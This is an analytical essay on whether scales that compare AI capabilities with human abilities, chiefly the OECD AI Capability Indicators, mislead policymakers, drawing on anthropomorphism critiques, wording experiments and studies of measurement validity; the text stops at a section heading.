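# Do scales comparing AI capabilities with human abilities mislead policy through anthropomorphism?

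## How the OECD scale and similar scales work, and the case for them

A human-comparison scale describes what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by comparing it with what people can do. Companies and research groups have proposed several since 2023. The one with the most official standing comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In June 2025 the OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine scales that each run from problems AI solved long ago to "full human equivalence". The indicators are intended for governments that have to decide what schools should teach and judge which jobs may change.

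Critics, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, argue that comparing AI with human abilities describes machines in human terms and mismeasures them. (Bender objects even to the word "capabilities".) Their charge is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, such as understanding or intention, to something that may lack them. Defenders reply that policymakers can understand a comparison with people but not raw scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Both sides could be right, since a scale can be easy to understand and still wrong. A reader might credit software with a mind, or underestimate it because of a low mark.

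The OECD did take some care over vocabulary. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, its chapter on method, says in a note that it uses "capability" for what AI can do and "ability" for what humans can do. Most people use the two words interchangeably, so few readers will notice the distinction.

### Nine domains, five levels

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked with OECD staff on the scales over five years. Another 25 researchers reviewed the result in late 2024, some judging the whole framework and others a single scale in their field.

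Every scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means reproducing all aspects of the human ability. On the language scale, for example, a level 1 system matches keywords, as early search engines did. A level 2 system produces grammatical sentences. A level 3 system reliably gets meanings right and shows some problem solving. A level 4 system interprets context and can handle languages with little written material. A level 5 system handles tone and humour, thinks critically and keeps learning.

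The OECD writes that formal tests with comparable results for machines and people would ideally support each scale. Many areas have no such tests, so the experts used whatever evidence they could find and filled the gaps with their own judgement. They needed much more judgement for some scales than for others. The table lists the November 2024 ratings, the systems that earned them and the evidence the OECD describes for each scale. Developers train large language models (LLMs) on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train them further to follow instructions.

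| Domain | Level | Systems at that level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o | Benchmarks for half of the field's roughly 40 task types |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's board-game program | Example systems; no comprehensive benchmark exists |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs | Analysis of how systems work, more than test results |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision software | A sample of 120 applications; judgements on 32 component skills |
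| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Example systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and solvers | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | LLMs | Three benchmarks, question by question |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Literature, workshops and interviews |

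Some of this evidence is unusual. For the 32 component skills of vision, the experts combined their own reading of the literature with a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. For the metacognition scale, unlike the others, the developers rated tasks by demand level, meaning how much of a given ability a task requires, and wrote the descriptions without referring to AI or humans. That scale is therefore hardly built as a comparison with humans, although the OECD presents its result in the same format as those of the other eight.

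The column's format also invites readers to see the nine marks as one system's profile, like a pupil's school report. No system had this profile, because the OECD rates the best systems of any kind. The 3 for creativity belongs to a program that plays board games, and the 2 for problem solving belongs to an old type of planning software. LLMs alone were typically at level 2 in creativity, according to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, and at level 1 in problem solving, according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a plain-language defence of the project by its own team. Systems can also get the same mark for different abilities. In social interaction, GPT-4o got a 2 for its social memory, while AIBO got a 2 for having a body and some basic perception. Someone who pictures "AI" as a single agent with all nine abilities will overrate every actual system on the list. The OECD states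 all this in its commentary, but the format still gives the wrong impression.

### Why every rating was a 2 or a 3

The OECD concedes that the clustering of the ratings is "an indirect consequence of our approach". The experts ordered each scale to follow its field's progress from past to future, with what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. Current AI therefore tends to be rated near the middle.

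So the number gives little information about how far AI was from people in 2024. The level descriptions give some, because they name particular things that systems could and could not do. But *From PISA to AI* relies on the number for its headline conclusion that AI "is still well behind humans across all scales". Because the top two levels were reserved for tasks that were difficult for AI, hardly any other result was possible. The OECD also notes that, at the bottom of the scales, machines are often faster and more accurate than any person.

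The order of the levels is a judgement too. On the creativity scale, arguing a point successfully in a political debate is a level 3 task and writing a good wedding speech is a level 4 task. The experts also disagreed about when AI would stop hallucinating (producing false statements as if they were facts). The knowledge scale puts this at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts the critical evaluation of knowledge, which is much the same thing, at level 3. The OECD acknowledges the mismatch and suggests that later versions may need to harmonise the scales.

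Another difficulty is that the scales don't compare AI with the same kind of human. Level 4 of the creativity scale corresponds to the general population, and level 5 to world-class creators, with an internationally bestselling autobiography among the example tasks. The top level for manipulation is a skilled human working under strict time limits, and for vision it is simply human vision. Some top levels exceed what any person can do. A level 5 language system can process or learn any language on the fly from small datasets, and a level 5 social system has "unlimited, adaptive social memory". Yet *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, in which the OECD illustrates the use of the scales, tentatively places ordinary teaching tasks at level 5 in both language and social interaction, even though no teacher has unlimited memory.

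The OECD admits part of this. It says that the scales vary between average and expert performance, and it lists a clearer human baseline (the score of a specified group of people on the same test) among its next steps. Until that happens, "full human equivalence" means something different in each row. In practice, this mostly makes AI look weaker. For example, the scale would rate a system as creative as most people at 4, below human level.

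The OECD also gives two different standards for reaching a level. In the overview, it requires a system to "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the level. In the chapter on method, it writes that AI at a given level can simulate *all* aspects of the capability up to that level. The choice of standard affects at least one rating, the one for language. The experts placed LLMs on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 because the models had many of the level 3 features but reasoned poorly, hallucinated and could not learn as they went along. They were rated 3 under the "most" standard but would have been rated 2 under the "all" standard.

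In November 2025 the OECD published a technical report that detailed all nine indicators and included a draft indicator of consciousness, which it had left out of the beta version. Ten days later Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, a summary on a European Union platform for digital skills, described the project as having established ten capability indicators, with consciousness as the last. The count is defensible, since the report does contain ten scales, but the summary listed a draft that the OECD had held back alongside vision and language as a scale for grading machines. A single web page proves little about how officials read the scales. It does show how quickly a caveat can be lost between an expert report and a summary of it, and this is the kind of loss that critics of anthropomorphism fear.

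### The OECD's case

The argument for the scales starts with how hard the alternative, benchmark scores, is to interpret. *From PISA to AI* takes the score of 0.893 that OpenAI's model o1 achieved on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and asks whether this means that AI is ready for use throughout the economy. Nobody outside a small group of specialists can tell, and the OECD adds that even AI researchers do not know how such results relate to performance in real situations. The European Union's AI Act requires regular monitoring of AI capabilities, so governments will have to rely on some measure of them. They can understand a sentence such as "robots can put toy blocks into a container but cannot yet set a table", which is roughly what the rating of 2 for manipulation means.

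That much is hard to deny, but whether officials also read the scales correctly is a separate, empirical question. In its chapters on method and policy use, the OECD argues that they do but cites no trial in which officials used the scales.

The OECD also defends rating AI by capabilities rather than tasks. Labour economists usually break occupations down into tasks and ask which of them a machine could do. But there are thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, too many to follow, and a typical task draws on several skills that AI may affect quite differently. Nine capabilities are few enough to follow, and rating them separately shows the unevenness of AI, which a single average score would hide. This seems to be the strongest part of the case. However, the OECD acknowledges that the indicators are too broad for evaluating specific AI applications. A hospital, for example,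 could not choose diagnostic software based on a vision rating of 3.

The scales are also meant to help governments assess AI progress independently of the companies. Some technology leaders say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. The OECD understands AGI as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities, and it offers level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark, so that governments can check such claims themselves. An intergovernmental body that answers to the public is a sensible choice for this work. For now, though, the checking consists of experts reading published evidence. The OECD planned a workshop in 2026 on levels that lack adequate tests, with initial work on new assessments in 2027. Until those tests exist, a government can compare a company's claim with an expert panel's opinion, which is useful but falls short of verification.

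The remaining argument for these scales is that their reference point is stable. Researchers keep replacing benchmarks as AI masters them, while human abilities stay more or less fixed. A framework based on human abilities will therefore "remain stable and informative amid rapid AI progress", in the OECD's words, until AI surpasses the full range of human performance.

### Two years on

The ratings are now two years old. They were already seven months old when the OECD published them, and the team said that "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, would have to wait for the next edition, planned for early 2026. In *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on the European Commission's website, the OECD team still called the indicators a beta version and said that keeping them up to date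 was one of its two priorities for 2026. In June 2026, the publications page of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed no updated edition. None seems to have come out since, although the OECD could have changed ratings in its online tool without issuing a report. The OECD did publish *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), which builds on the indicators to estimate how far AI could do the work of each occupation.

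The ratings look most dated in problem solving. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This means that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic steps and no fewer. Mathematicians had worked on the exponent for decades, and many expected it to be 2. The same month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding the set of links with the least total length that connects a network, another problem open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

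Strictly speaking, these results do not refute the rating of 2, because the problem-solving scale sorts problems mainly by how much work it takes to turn a situation into a well-defined problem, not by how hard they are. At level 1 the problem comes fully specified, in equations or logical constraints. At level 2 it comes in the standard concepts of a field, and at level 3 in everyday language. From level 4 upward, the system has to notice in a messy social setting that there is a problem at all. The exponent of matrix multiplication is about as well defined as a problem can be, and even a machine that settled every open question in mathematics could remain at level 2 on that evidence alone.

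The 1 that the team gave to LLMs, because they were brittle and hallucinated, is plainly out of date. Even if a new panel confirmed the 2 for the domain as a whole, most readers of "problem solving: 2 out of 5, well behind humans" would underestimate AI, because few would guess that a system with that score could do research mathematics beyond what the best mathematicians had managed.

The OECD is right that the top of its scale is stable, but wrong about the levels below it. Human abilities stay roughly constant, so level 5 can stay where it is once the OECD decides which humans it means. But the experts ordered levels 1 to 4 by what AI found easy or hard in 2024, so the constancy of human abilities doesn't keep those levels stable. Each level also combines several features on the assumption that AI will acquire them together. Level 4 of the language scale, for example, combines complex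 analysis with continuous learning, so a model that reasons superbly but stops learning when its training ends could meet only half the description. A defender can fairly answer that such a model lacks something people have and that the scale is right to record this, but a single number doesn't show a minister which half is missing.

### Roles and percentiles

OpenAI has used a much simpler scale. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five levels: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a highly educated person, agents that act on a user's behalf, innovators that help with invention, and organisations, meaning AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. The scale is easy to follow, and it is the most openly anthropomorphic of the designs because every level is a role that people or groups of people fill. Its main weakness is that the published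 descriptions of these roles included no tests or pass marks, so a company can announce that it has reached the next level and outsiders have no agreed way to dispute it. Systems may also not reach the levels in order, since one might help with invention before it can run errands reliably.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, based its scale on percentiles of human performance. The "Levels of AGI" that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 rate a system's performance and separately classify it as narrow or general. Level 0 means no AI, and level 1 covers "emerging" systems. According to the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. AlphaGo,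 the program that beat the world's best Go players, counted as a narrow virtuoso. The large models of 2023 counted as "emerging AGI", according to *AGI Defined*, a news summary of the proposal.

A percentile is more exact than "human equivalence" only if somebody has tested the people being compared. The OECD objects that "outperforms 100% of humans" is abstract and difficult to measure in practice. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) makes the related criticism that whether a system is "human-level" depends on the benchmark and on the people who took it, and those samples are often small or recruited for convenience. It proposes tying each level to a proportion of the whole distribution of human performance, instead of to a single reference point such as "the average person" or "an expert". This argument counts against the OECD's shifting baseline at least as much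 as against DeepMind's scale, and also against *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which uses a "well-educated adult" as its only reference point and reduces the comparison to a score from 0% to 100%.

DeepMind's own researchers have since partly answered the objection. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition. Evaluators would give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private to avoid contamination (the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data). A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. The framework explicitly covers what a system accomplishes and leaves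 open how it does so, which removes one common source of anthropomorphism.

However, the 2023 levels referred to skilled adults, while the 2026 framework calls for a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A program at the 90th percentile of that broader group in legal reasoning could still be worse than most lawyers, so the 90th percentile means different things in the two DeepMind frameworks. Burnell and colleagues write that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They also worry about construct validity, or how well a test measures the general ability it is meant to measure.

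*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) does not report any ratings yet. Its profiles are of three hypothetical systems, because Burnell and Kelly consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they published the framework in March 2026, they announced a public competition to build the missing tests. Metacognition and social interaction are also among the domains where the OECD had already given AI a 2.

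## Whether human words for machine behaviour mislead readers

The OECD and Google DeepMind rate software under headings such as "metacognition", "social interaction" and "reasoning", which are words for things that people do. Bender's objection starts with the headings themselves, before any software is rated.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving pieces of code names such as UNDERSTAND and then assuming that the code understood something. He wrote that a researcher who does this "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", and should rename the code G0034 to see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". According to the web note *wishful mnemonics* (2023), Mitchell later listed their lure among the common fallacies in thinking about AI.

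McDermott did not object to descriptive names in general. The blog post *danger of suggestive terminology* reproduces a longer passage in which he called it "liberating and enlightening" for ordinary programmers to refer to parts of a program by their purposes. Anyone can check whether a routine named SORT sorts a list, but nobody had a comparable check for understanding.

### From a label to misplaced trust

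Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, extended this complaint about programmers to the public. (Nanna Inie, at the IT University of Copenhagen, studies how people use technology.) They argue that a label affects what readers infer about a system, which affects how far they trust it and then whom they hold responsible when something goes wrong. Bender could be right that a label is unjustified but wrong that it misleads readers, because the second claim depends on how readers interpret the label.

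One argument that human words mislead readers is that a label such as "reasoning" assumes what still has to be shown. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes claims about "capabilities" as extrapolations from performance on specific, finite benchmarks, and considers them unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its outputs. A rival explanation for LLMs is that the system models which words tend to follow which, and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning.

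*Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* (Bender, 2024) follows one label through three publications. SuperGLUE's developers described their benchmark of English-language tasks as a "rigorous test of language understanding". Microsoft then announced in 2021 that its model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and the press reported that the model had outperformed humans in understanding language. Readers ended up with a much bigger claim than the scores supported, and this did not require anyone to lie.

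Readers then credit the system with the rest of the human ability. Someone who hears that software "understands" contracts may expect it to notice whatever a lawyer would notice. Bender points to ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, mostly turning the user's own statements into questions, and Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise that it understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked for privacy while using it, and psychologists talked about using it to widen access to therapy. Bender argues that people make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it, even when a machine produced it. That seems right about chatbots, but it is weaker evidence about the OECD scales, because someone reading a rating in a table isn't conversing with a machine.

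Bender and Inie argue that human words for machine behaviour lead people to misplace trust and obscure who is responsible. A sentence such as "ChatGPT helps the students" presents the software as the actor and leaves out the people who built it or chose to use it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* gives the example of "hallucination", which people use for failures as different as missing source material, an unclear prompt, manipulated training data and plausible text that nobody verified. Each has a different remedy, and often a different person should have applied it. The OECD gave hallucination as one reason for its low ratings of LLMs, but an official who reads this can't tell which of these failures to worry about.

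Bender and Inie would replace "capabilities" with "functionalities" that serve people's purposes. They would say what a model is "good for", since "good at" suggests that it has skills. In a longer paper with the linguist Peter Zukerman, they class "capabilities" among the words that presuppose cognition, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*. They would also replace "image recognition" with "image labeling" and "speech recognition" with "automatic transcription".

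Bender and Inie's essay is mainly about companies and the media and does not mention the OECD indicators. Applying its argument to them is an inference, although a small one, since the indicators have "capability" in their name. Bender also describes, in the encyclopedia article, how grouping protein folding, board games, translation and chat as "AI" creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. This point may fit the OECD indicators better, since readers can easily misread their column of nine marks in the same way.

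The claim about finite tests is less convincing than it used to be. It still applies to benchmark scores, but the exponent of matrix multiplication was never a benchmark question with an answer key. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what anyone calls the process that produced it. Bender can still decline to call that process "reasoning", and one proof doesn't establish a general ability. But the remaining disagreement is largely about how the system works, which matters less to a ministry planning for its effects than what the system can do.

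### Harmless shorthand

In "Talking About Large Language Models", first circulated in 2022, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London argued that describing machines as if they had minds becomes risky with LLMs, because their output is good enough for people to take such descriptions literally. Saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park does no harm, because nobody then tries to reason with the phone. Shanahan drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. As a corrective, he explained that someone who asks a bare LLM who first walked on the Moon is in effect asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of the text used in training.

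Bender objects to the word itself, while Shanahan objects to taking it literally. Shanahan's approach allows for an advantage of human vocabulary, which often helps people predict behaviour well. The easiest way to guess a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win. A complete description of its calculations would be more accurate but useless to an opponent.

The shorthand can also predict wrongly. In 2023 Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Nature* that people think of a chatbot as playing a character. Brogan, in *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*, Imperial's news article on the proposal, noted that chatbots can give people a compelling sense of talking to a fellow human. Role play lets a user say that the character is lying or afraid without saying so of the software. One of the paper's examples is the game of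 twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may have settled on nothing, so that a user who regenerates the final answer gets a different object that fits all the earlier replies. "It is thinking of an object" is then simply false, and it leads to a wrong prediction. (Newer models that write out hidden working before they reply could settle on an object first, so the example fits the chatbots of 2023 best.)

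Some readers took Shanahan's first paper to mean that LLMs are only next-word predictors. In a note of December 2024, Shanahan rejected that reading and said the paper was about the use and misuse of words, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, not about metaphysics. Critics of the OECD therefore can't cite Shanahan to support the view that machines never understand anything.

The OECD does fairly well by Shanahan's standard. It reserves "ability" for people and often writes that AI can "simulate" a capability, a sign that the human word isn't meant literally. But anyone who reads only the table will miss both warnings. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses "glosslighting" to mean exploiting technical terms that keep their human associations, which makes a claim sound more substantial than its technical meaning justifies. It would be unfair to accuse the OECD of doing this for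 effect, since its headline was how far AI lags behind people. But an expert and a minister can still take different claims from the same row.

### One descriptor in Bender's terms

At level 3 of the OECD's language scale, systems "reliably understand and generate semantic meaning". Following Bender and Inie's advice, a writer would say who uses the system, what goes in and what comes out. The result might be:

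People can use these systems to turn one text into another, such as a report into a summary or a question into an answer. On the kinds of task researchers have tested, the meaning of the output is usually correct.

This version is better because it tells readers that the claim rests on tests and that somebody has to check the output. It also gives them less reason to suppose that the system would understand a text as its author meant it. The rewrite exposes a problem unrelated to anthropomorphism as well, because "usually" prompts readers to ask how often. The OECD's own experts noted that LLMs hallucinated, so "reliably" may well be the most dangerous word in the original for a hospital or a court.

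However, the functional version is about five times as long as the original, and a table with 45 such entries would be hard to read. More importantly, it covers only the tasks that researchers have tested, and benchmarks existed for only about half of the field's task types. A school authority may want to know whether the software can handle an untested task, such as answering a pupil's muddled question about a local history project. The authority could infer an answer from the word "understand", though possibly a wrong one. The functional version is more honest because it implies nothing about untested tasks, but it leaves the authority to guess.

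One compromise is to keep one short human word in the table and list the tasks, the error rate and the known failures directly underneath. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how much the human word misleads people, which researchers have tested.

### Experiments on wording

Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Bender, ran one of the most direct tests in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote a human-sounding pitch and a plain one for each product. Each of the 954 participants saw one product in a pair described in human terms and the other in plain terms, assigned at random, and chose the one they would trust more or the one they thought would give better output. Participants chose the product described in human terms 51.0% of the time when asked about personal trust and 50.9% of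 the time when asked about output. Neither figure differed significantly from the 50% expected if wording made no difference.

The researchers did find a small but statistically significant preference for pitches that described a product as knowing, believing or deciding, which won about 53% of choices over two studies. But the preference came almost entirely from the first study, where such pitches won 56.5% of choices about personal trust. In the second study, the researchers used this kind of wording for different products, and the figure fell to 49.8%. They gave the original products, recommendation software and personal assistants, another kind of human wording, and these still tended to do better with it. The effect may therefore have more to do with those products than with words about thinking.

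Plain wording misled some people too. The plain pitch for Cameron, an AI e-mail assistant, called it "automatic pattern matching", and one participant said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Only a few participants made this mistake, and the study can't show how common it would be elsewhere. Still, this is a problem for Bender's remedy, because the more accurate description produced the misplaced trust.

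Other researchers have varied only the name of the technology. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), by Markus Langer and colleagues, reports two such studies, with 397 and 622 participants. Participants attributed more human qualities to "artificial intelligence" than to most of the other terms, yet they trusted it less than an "algorithm". The term did not affect whether they expected the system to outperform a person. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (2026), by Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, also measured behaviour. In the larger of its two studies, with 568 participants, people were more likely to follow advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot", both in predicting share prices and in judging romantic attraction. People trusted the more human-sounding label less in both projects, so anthropomorphism doesn't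 automatically lead to trust.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested something closer to reading policy documents. Their participants, all living in the United States, read seven or eight pages of articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems. Half read versions that used human language, saying for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A further group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 responses. They compared answers before and after the reading on 13 measures, including who was responsible for harm and whether AI would match doctors and teachers.

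When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which concerned the future competence of AI teachers. The results for LLMs alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on the one about teachers. The measures also covered the last step of Bender's argument. In the combined results, human wording did not noticeably change how much responsibility participants assigned to developers, users or the AI itself.

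This null result is more informative because the articles about catastrophe did change people's minds in one sitting. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if those articles had changed opinions of AI's effect on society than if they had not. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was 37. Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text says may matter more than its style. This suggests that an OECD rating like "2 out of 5, well behind humans" could mislead readers more than the word "understand" does, and in the opposite direction from the one Bender fears.

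These experiments mostly don't test how readers generalise from what a system has done to what it hasn't, which is the step that matters most for a capability scale. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came nearest. In it, 270 Reddit users saw an AI assistant with either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. People who saw three functions thought the assistant more versatile, which is a reasonable inference. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither the extra functions nor the rationale had any other reliable effect on the six outcomes. Participants who rated the assistant as more versatile tended to rate it as more intelligent, and those who rated it as more intelligent also tended to find it more human and more trustworthy. But the researchers measured these opinions at the same time, so the pattern doesn't show that one caused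 another.

There are good reasons not to treat the matter as settled. Hou and colleagues point out that a small effect could build up over years of exposure, and can matter when a text reaches millions of people or shapes an important decision. Their participants had also formed their opinions in a world that already calls the technology "intelligent", and a few pages of careful prose may not change those opinions.

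These participants were also not officials choosing a policy. Officials may read more critically and have technical advisers, or they may have only ten minutes and a one-page summary. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving half of a group of officials the OECD's level 3 descriptor and the other half a functional version, and asking both halves which untested tasks they would let the software do.

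## Whether a test made for people measures the same thing in a machine

Even a well-worded scale can mislead if its tests measure the wrong thing. Much of the evidence for the OECD's language rating came from benchmarks, and Google DeepMind's 2026 framework proposes giving people and machines the same tasks and comparing their results directly. Mitchell objects that a person and a machine can get the same score for different reasons. The same score may therefore show a general ability in the person but something much narrower in the machine.

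### What a human test takes for granted

An examiner sees a candidate answer perhaps fifty questions and infers that the candidate could answer thousands of others. Mitchell (2023) argues in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* that this is reasonable for people because they can't memorise vast amounts of text related to the questions, and because those who answer a question correctly can usually answer a similar one.

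Neither assumption is safe for an LLM. Critics of OpenAI's contamination checks found that GPT-4 did much better on coding problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones, so it had probably seen the older problems. A business-school professor gave ChatGPT an A+ for its answer to an exam question, but when Mitchell gave it a new question about the same concept, its answer was incoherent. A program that classified skin tumours from photographs relied heavily on whether the picture included a ruler, because photographs of harmless tumours tended not to include one. A medical student is unlikely to use this shortcut, so an exam for medical students needn't be designed to prevent it.

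Animal psychologists have faced the same problem. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of a 2025 lecture, Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. A 1904 study concluded that the ability was genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had shown that Hans was reading the questioner's expressions, since the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when it couldn't see the questioner's face. Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran a similar check on puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?", on which GPT-3 had reached human level. When they shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse.

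Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, express this worry as a formal condition called measurement invariance. It requires that a person and a machine with the same amount of a trait have the same chance of getting each score. In symbols, *F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*), where *X* is the score, *ξ* the trait and *g* the test-taker's group. Psychologists check this before they use a test in a new country or age group, and Sühr and colleagues want AI researchers to do the same or develop tests specifically for AI. Their example is personality questionnaires, on which people's averages often fall near the middle of a five-point scale. Because some items are scored in reverse, a model that gives the same reply to every item can also average near the middle and look typically human without having a personality.

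*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) likewise lists the use of human benchmarks among five anthropomorphic assumptions in the field. But the objection doesn't apply equally to all tests. A personality score is meaningful only as a measure of the trait, whereas a program that passes its tests does at least what they check, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Problems arise when somebody infers a general ability from the score, and the levels of a human-comparison scale are claims about general abilities.

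### Right answers from the wrong rule

Mitchell's group tested that inference in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), using a set of 480 puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. There are 30 puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". The group gave the puzzles to three models and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. Performance is the share of grids a model gets right, and competence is its grasp of the concepts, which correct grids are supposed to show.

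OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the puzzles right when it received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, got 73.0% right. By the usual standard, o3 had overtaken people at abstract reasoning.

The rules suggest otherwise. In one puzzle the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the numbers that occurred least often and returned the second smallest of them. This gave the right grid, but the numbers were only codes for colours, so a person looking at the picture could not have found that rule. The table compares the models in the setting for which the researchers classified all three models' rules, with Python tools available. (Without tools, o3 did slightly better on text.)

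| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct text grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | about 7% (from images) | 73.0% | not comparable |

Mitchell summarises the text results this way: when the answer was correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. The human figure excludes the roughly 19% of people's rules for correct answers that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been shortcuts, people would have matched o3. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than about 20 points. People might also have used number tricks if they had seen numbers, but nobody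 has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, and they seem to be right about that.

When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated the models' ability to identify the concepts. The best score was only 29.2%, but o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, so they could identify the rule and still produce the wrong picture. Because accuracy overstated this ability in the other format, no fixed discount on AI scores would correct the comparison with people.

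These were models from 2025. In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues published 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts in *ConceptARC at Scale*, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the strongest systems of late 2026 were not included. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

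Some of that drop comes from requiring all ten grids to be right. A solver with an independent 95% chance of getting each grid right would complete only 60% of the sets. At 63.5% per grid, the same solver would complete about 1%, so the model's 23% suggests that it had a complete rule for a fair number of puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues compared the models with one another and not with people, so the 23% doesn't show how close the model is to human level.

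They also recorded a model's internal activity just after it had read the three examples, and tested whether puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than puzzles that needed different ones. They did in up to 73.4% of comparisons in Qwen3.5-27B, against 50% by chance, and in 71.6% when only puzzles that looked alike were compared. So the model's activity had some abstract structure, although it grouped puzzles more by operation than by the concepts the designers had in mind. This evidence is a correlation, so it is unknown whether the model uses the structure to solve the puzzles.

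A more direct approach is to ask the solver to use the same rule in several ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) test five uses in *PotARCin*, reasoning that a solver who really understands a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid.

### The bag of popcorn

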